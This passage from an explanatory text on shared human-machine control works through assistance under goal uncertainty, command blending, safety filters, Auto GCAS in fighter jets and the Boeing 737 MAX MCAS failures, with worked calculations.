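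A warning also has to suit the person, like the reminders described earlier that are matched to a user's memory, and no warning will help someone who is unconscious.

### Compensating elsewhere

A machine can leave the operator's action alone and compensate for its effect on the mission. If the operator drives a robot towards the casualty while gas builds up, the software can send a second robot to the valve. This helps whether the operator overlooked the gas or decided that the casualty came first. If the operator knew that another team was already closing the valve, the only loss is an unnecessary trip.

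This approach requires spare capacity, and it can hide a problem until it is too large to manage. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) notes that automatic systems can compensate for a developing fault while giving people too little information to diagnose it in time. For example, an autopilot may correct for a growing fault until it reaches the limit of its authority, leaving the pilot with an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control. The software that sends the second robot should therefore show the operator what it has done and why.

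### Helping before the goal is clear

A machine can sometimes help with the operator's own task before it knows the goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell developed a method for this in 2015. Their robot chooses the action *a* that minimises

Σ P(g) · C(s, a, g)

where the sum runs over every possible goal g. P(g) is the probability of that goal, and C(s, a, g) is the expected cost of taking the action in state s and then acting as well as possible for that goal. The robot in the earlier game of doors and keys used a similar rule.

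Suppose the operator is still driving along the entrance corridor. Both the casualty and the valve lie beyond the junction, so steering around debris on the way to the junction helps with either goal. The robot can help immediately, even if each goal has a probability of 50%.

At the junction, the best action depends on the goal. The correct corridor takes four minutes and the wrong one six. Pausing for half a minute to let the operator reveal the goal, then taking the correct corridor, would take 4.5 minutes.

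| Probability of the casualty goal | Expected time if the robot turns left | Expected time if it turns right | Expected time if it pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 70% | 4.6 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 80% | 4.4 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The robot should therefore turn left once the probability of the casualty goal exceeds 75%.

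Javdani and colleagues compared their method with one that first predicts a single goal and then blends its own input with the person's. Participants used a joystick to make a robot arm grasp objects. They finished faster and gave less input with the new method, but their ratings were mixed. Some valued the speed, while others wanted more control.

The method keeps the calculation manageable by assuming that the goal will become known after the next step. It therefore cannot properly estimate the benefit of asking a question or plan for lasting uncertainty. If the operator also paused at the junction to see what the robot would do, the robot could keep pausing, each time expecting to learn the goal half a minute later.

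### Blending the two inputs

In a framework that Dragan and Srinivasa published in 2013, the robot predicts what the operator wants and combines the two inputs:

final command = (1 − α) · operator's command + α · robot's command

The weight α ranges from 0, which gives the operator full control, to 1, which gives the robot full control. It can rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid robot, which gave limited help, with an aggressive one, which took more control. People tended to prefer the aggressive robot when the task was hard and its prediction was right, and the timid robot when the task was easy and its prediction was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that α should depend on the task and the person as well as on the robot's confidence.

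When the robot infers the wrong goal, the operator has to counteract its assistance. Suppose the operator commands 1 metre per second to the right and the assistance commands the same speed to the left. If α is 0.3, the robot moves right at only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 metres per second, and the operator would have to command almost 1.9 metres per second to restore the intended speed. If α is 0.6, the operator's original command leaves the robot moving left at 0.2 metres per second.

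The mistake can also reinforce itself. As the robot pulls the operator towards the wrong goal, the new position may make that goal look more likely, which raises α further. Zurek and colleagues' method of returning control, described earlier, cannot help when a wrong goal on the list fits the movements well.

Blending the operator's commands with the robot's can be unsafe even when the robot correctly infers what the operator intends. If the operator steers to the left of a pillar and the robot steers to the right, averaging their commands can send the robot straight into it. The final command therefore needs a separate safety check.

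### Limiting a command

A *safety filter* changes a command only as far as a limit requires. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, and the designer caps its closing speed at 0.5 per second times the remaining margin. If d is the distance to the wall in metres and u is the operator's commanded speed, the filter chooses the speed v that minimises

(v − u)², subject to v ≤ 0.5 · (d − 0.5)

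At 2.5 metres from the wall, the margin is 2 metres and the cap is 1 metre per second. A command of 3 metres per second is therefore reduced to 1, while a command of 0.8 passes unchanged.

| Distance to the wall | Highest closing speed allowed | Result of a 3 m/s command | Result of a 0.8 m/s command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 m | 4 m/s | 3 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
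| 0.7 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

If the operator keeps pushing forward, the margin halves about every 1.4 seconds but never reaches zero. A function that measures the margin and supports a rule like this is called a *control barrier function*.

The filter needs the distance to the wall, but not the operator's goal or the reason for the command. It works equally well against a slip, a false belief and a hand resting on the joystick. However, it also applies when the operator has a good reason to cross the limit. If the casualty is lying 0.3 metres from the wall, the filter will stop the robot from reaching them.

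The guarantee also depends on the robot braking as hard as the filter requires. An operator driving at 3 metres per second would reach the cap 6.5 metres from the wall, where the robot would have to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. A heavy robot that could brake at only 1 metre per second squared would exceed the cap, so its filter would have to account for braking distance.

Limits can also conflict. A robot that must stay 0.5 metres from every wall cannot enter a corridor less than a metre wide, even if the mission depends on it. A filter also keeps the robot within its limits but does not complete the mission, so it will not help an operator who drives safely into the wrong wing.

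### Filtering the machine's help

Uzun and Yildiz apply a safety filter to the automation's input instead of the pilot's. In their model, the aircraft receives the sum of two commands, one from the pilot and one from the automation. The filter chooses the assistance yₐ that minimises

‖yₐ − proposed assistance‖²

while keeping within the safety limits. Setting yₐ to zero always satisfies those limits, so the filter can always switch the assistance off and leave the pilot in control.

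Their limits concern the pilot's workload, which they define as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. If faulty assistance forces the pilot to double both the command and its rate of change, the workload quadruples.

Earlier systems adjusted their limits using measurements from the assisted flight, which can create a vicious cycle. Faulty assistance disturbs the aircraft and changes the pilot's workload, and the system then adapts to the disturbed flight and keeps allowing the faulty assistance.

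Uzun and Yildiz avoid this by running a model of the same pilot and aircraft without assistance. They use this model to set the acceptable range of workload, so faulty assistance cannot change that range, and they keep the actual flight close to the modelled one. They simulated an F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle, and tested four severe forms of unsafe assistance. The filter prevented the workload limits from drifting.

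The method assumes a well-trained pilot who can keep the aircraft stable alone. That assumption is reasonable when the automation is faulty and the pilot is capable. If the pilot has fainted, switching off the assistance could cause a crash.

### Recognising failure without a written limit

Designers cannot always set a limit as simple as a distance from a wall. In delicate work with two robot arms, a part may jam because of a slight misalignment the operator cannot see. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) train a system to recognise such failures from recordings of successful and failed attempts by experts and novices.

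They label every moment of a successful attempt +1 and every moment of a failed one −1. From these labels, the software learns a score for each command in each situation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the present and future labels, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a command that always leads to success would score up to 10 and one that always leads to failure could score −10. A command with an 80% chance of success would score up to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The training also lowers the scores of commands unlike those in the recordings, so that the software does not overestimate them.

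The robot assists only when the score of the operator's command falls below a threshold. Motors in the operator's control arm then push gently towards a safer movement, and push harder as the score drops further. The operator can feel the robot's advice and still resist it. Zhou and colleagues found higher success rates and lower workload with this method than with ordinary remote control or other shared-control methods.

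A low score can mean that similar commands led to failure, or that nobody tried the command in the recordings. An operator who improvises a good solution may therefore feel resistance, but can overcome it with some effort because the robot pushes instead of replacing the command. For the same reason, the robot is unsuitable for an operator who has lost consciousness.

### Taking over at the last moment

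The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that another large reduction in accident rates requires systems that can fly the aircraft out of danger as well as warn the pilot.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how it works:

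1. The system uses the aircraft's position and altitude to predict its path.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain.
3. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to avoid the ground.
4. If the pilot does not act, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

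In one case, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. The jet fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground. At first, the instructor could not tell whether the system or the student had recovered the jet. They learned which from a recording of the cockpit display.

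Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says that the system acts at the last instant. A simplified calculation shows how it can determine that moment. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second, so that it loses 177 metres of height every second. If rolling upright takes two seconds, the jet loses about 350 metres before the climb begins. The pull-up follows an arc with a radius of roughly

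250² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,600 metres

where 4 is the acceleration left, in multiples of gravity, after one of the five has offset the aircraft's weight. Levelling out along that arc takes another 1,600 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 470 metres. The system must therefore begin at least 820 metres above the ground, about 4.6 seconds before impact. At 1,000 metres, it can still give the pilot one more second.

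Intervening only at the last possible moment reduces the need to infer intent. A pilot diving towards the ground a minute before impact may be attacking a target, practising a manoeuvre or losing consciousness. Just before recovery becomes impossible, almost any goal the pilot could have requires pulling out of the dive, so the system does not need to determine whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or focused too long on a target.

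Its designers gave it three requirements, in this order:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must automatically steer the aircraft away from the ground.

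Preventing collisions is the lowest priority, so the designers accept that the system may fail to prevent some crashes if acting sooner would endanger or obstruct a capable pilot. The pilot can also override the system, which protects against a mistaken activation, although a disoriented pilot could override a correct one.

The order also affects whether pilots accept the system. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided needless activations, whether its recovery manoeuvres were similar to those they would choose, and on training. A pilot who expected frequent interruptions would have a reason to switch the system off.

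### What the record shows

The US Air Force had a working version of Auto GCAS in the early 1990s but halted the programme. According to Airman Magazine, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003 and found that the accident data did not include flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates. Using the missing figures, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

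Later tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were typical, the result suggests with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 550 real recoveries would fail. It is weaker evidence about emergencies that the tests did not reproduce.

The latest count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. In December 2026, Tal Galaor, head of its Israeli division, said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin gives the same figures on its website. An undated US Air Force page, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014.

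The number of saves depends partly on what counts as one. Popular Science reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits Auto GCAS with three saves in F-22s, including one in 2016 in which a disoriented pilot recovered after an alert. Lockheed Martin counts only one, in Alaska in 2020, when a disoriented pilot's jet was partly upside down and descending at about 600 miles per hour. Auto GCAS took control, and the jet finished recovering about 2,600 feet above the ground.

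These cases are harder to judge with the F-22 version because it uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot, whereas the F-16 version adjusts its recovery altitude to the terrain below. Descending below the F-22's set minimum may show that the pilot made a mistake, but not that a crash was certain.

Despite these differences, the evidence that Auto GCAS saves lives is strong. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it. Israel plans to install it in its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

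### When the automation is wrong

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, automation overrode pilots on the basis of false information. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, which can lead to a stall.

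The sensor reading was false on each flight. In Indonesia, it was about 21 degrees too high. In Ethiopia, soon after take-off, the left sensor showed about 75 degrees and the right about 15. MCAS used only one sensor on each flight, so it could not detect the disagreement.

The Indonesian crew raised the nose and MCAS pushed it down again more than 20 times. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that MCAS used, but then could not move the tail by hand at high speed. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators also found problems with maintenance, training and the crews' handling of the emergencies, but both crews were right that the nose needed to come up.

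| | Auto GCAS in the F-16 | The original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | The predicted path and a terrain map | One sensor reading |
| When it acted | At the last moment for recovery | When the reading was high enough |
| How long it acted | For one recovery, before returning control | For up to about ten seconds, then again if the reading stayed high |
| How pilots could stop it | A dedicated override | Switches that paused it or cut power to the motor |

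An override was not enough for the MAX crews. Before the first crash, Boeing's flight manuals did not describe MCAS, so pilots had to diagnose an unfamiliar system while several alarms sounded. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped some other automatic tail movements, did not stop MCAS. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut power to the motor and landed safely with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit.

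Uzun and Yildiz attribute the failures to a fixed division of authority combined with faulty sensor data. When the pilots opposed MCAS, it paused and then repeated its action, without treating their resistance as evidence that it might be wrong.

A machine could use that evidence. Suppose a danger signal is equally likely to be real or false. Assume that pilots would oppose the machine 90% of the time if the signal were false and 20% of the time if it were real. After one correction by the pilot, the probability of a false signal would be

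(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

A second independent correction would raise it to 95%. But a disoriented pilot's repeated corrections would not be independent, so the machine would do better to also check another sensor.

Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the readings show a dangerous angle, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is right, but switching MCAS off still leaves a conscious crew with a flyable aircraft. Auto GCAS has no equally safe response to doubtful data when the pilot is unconscious, because doing nothing may also lead to a crash.
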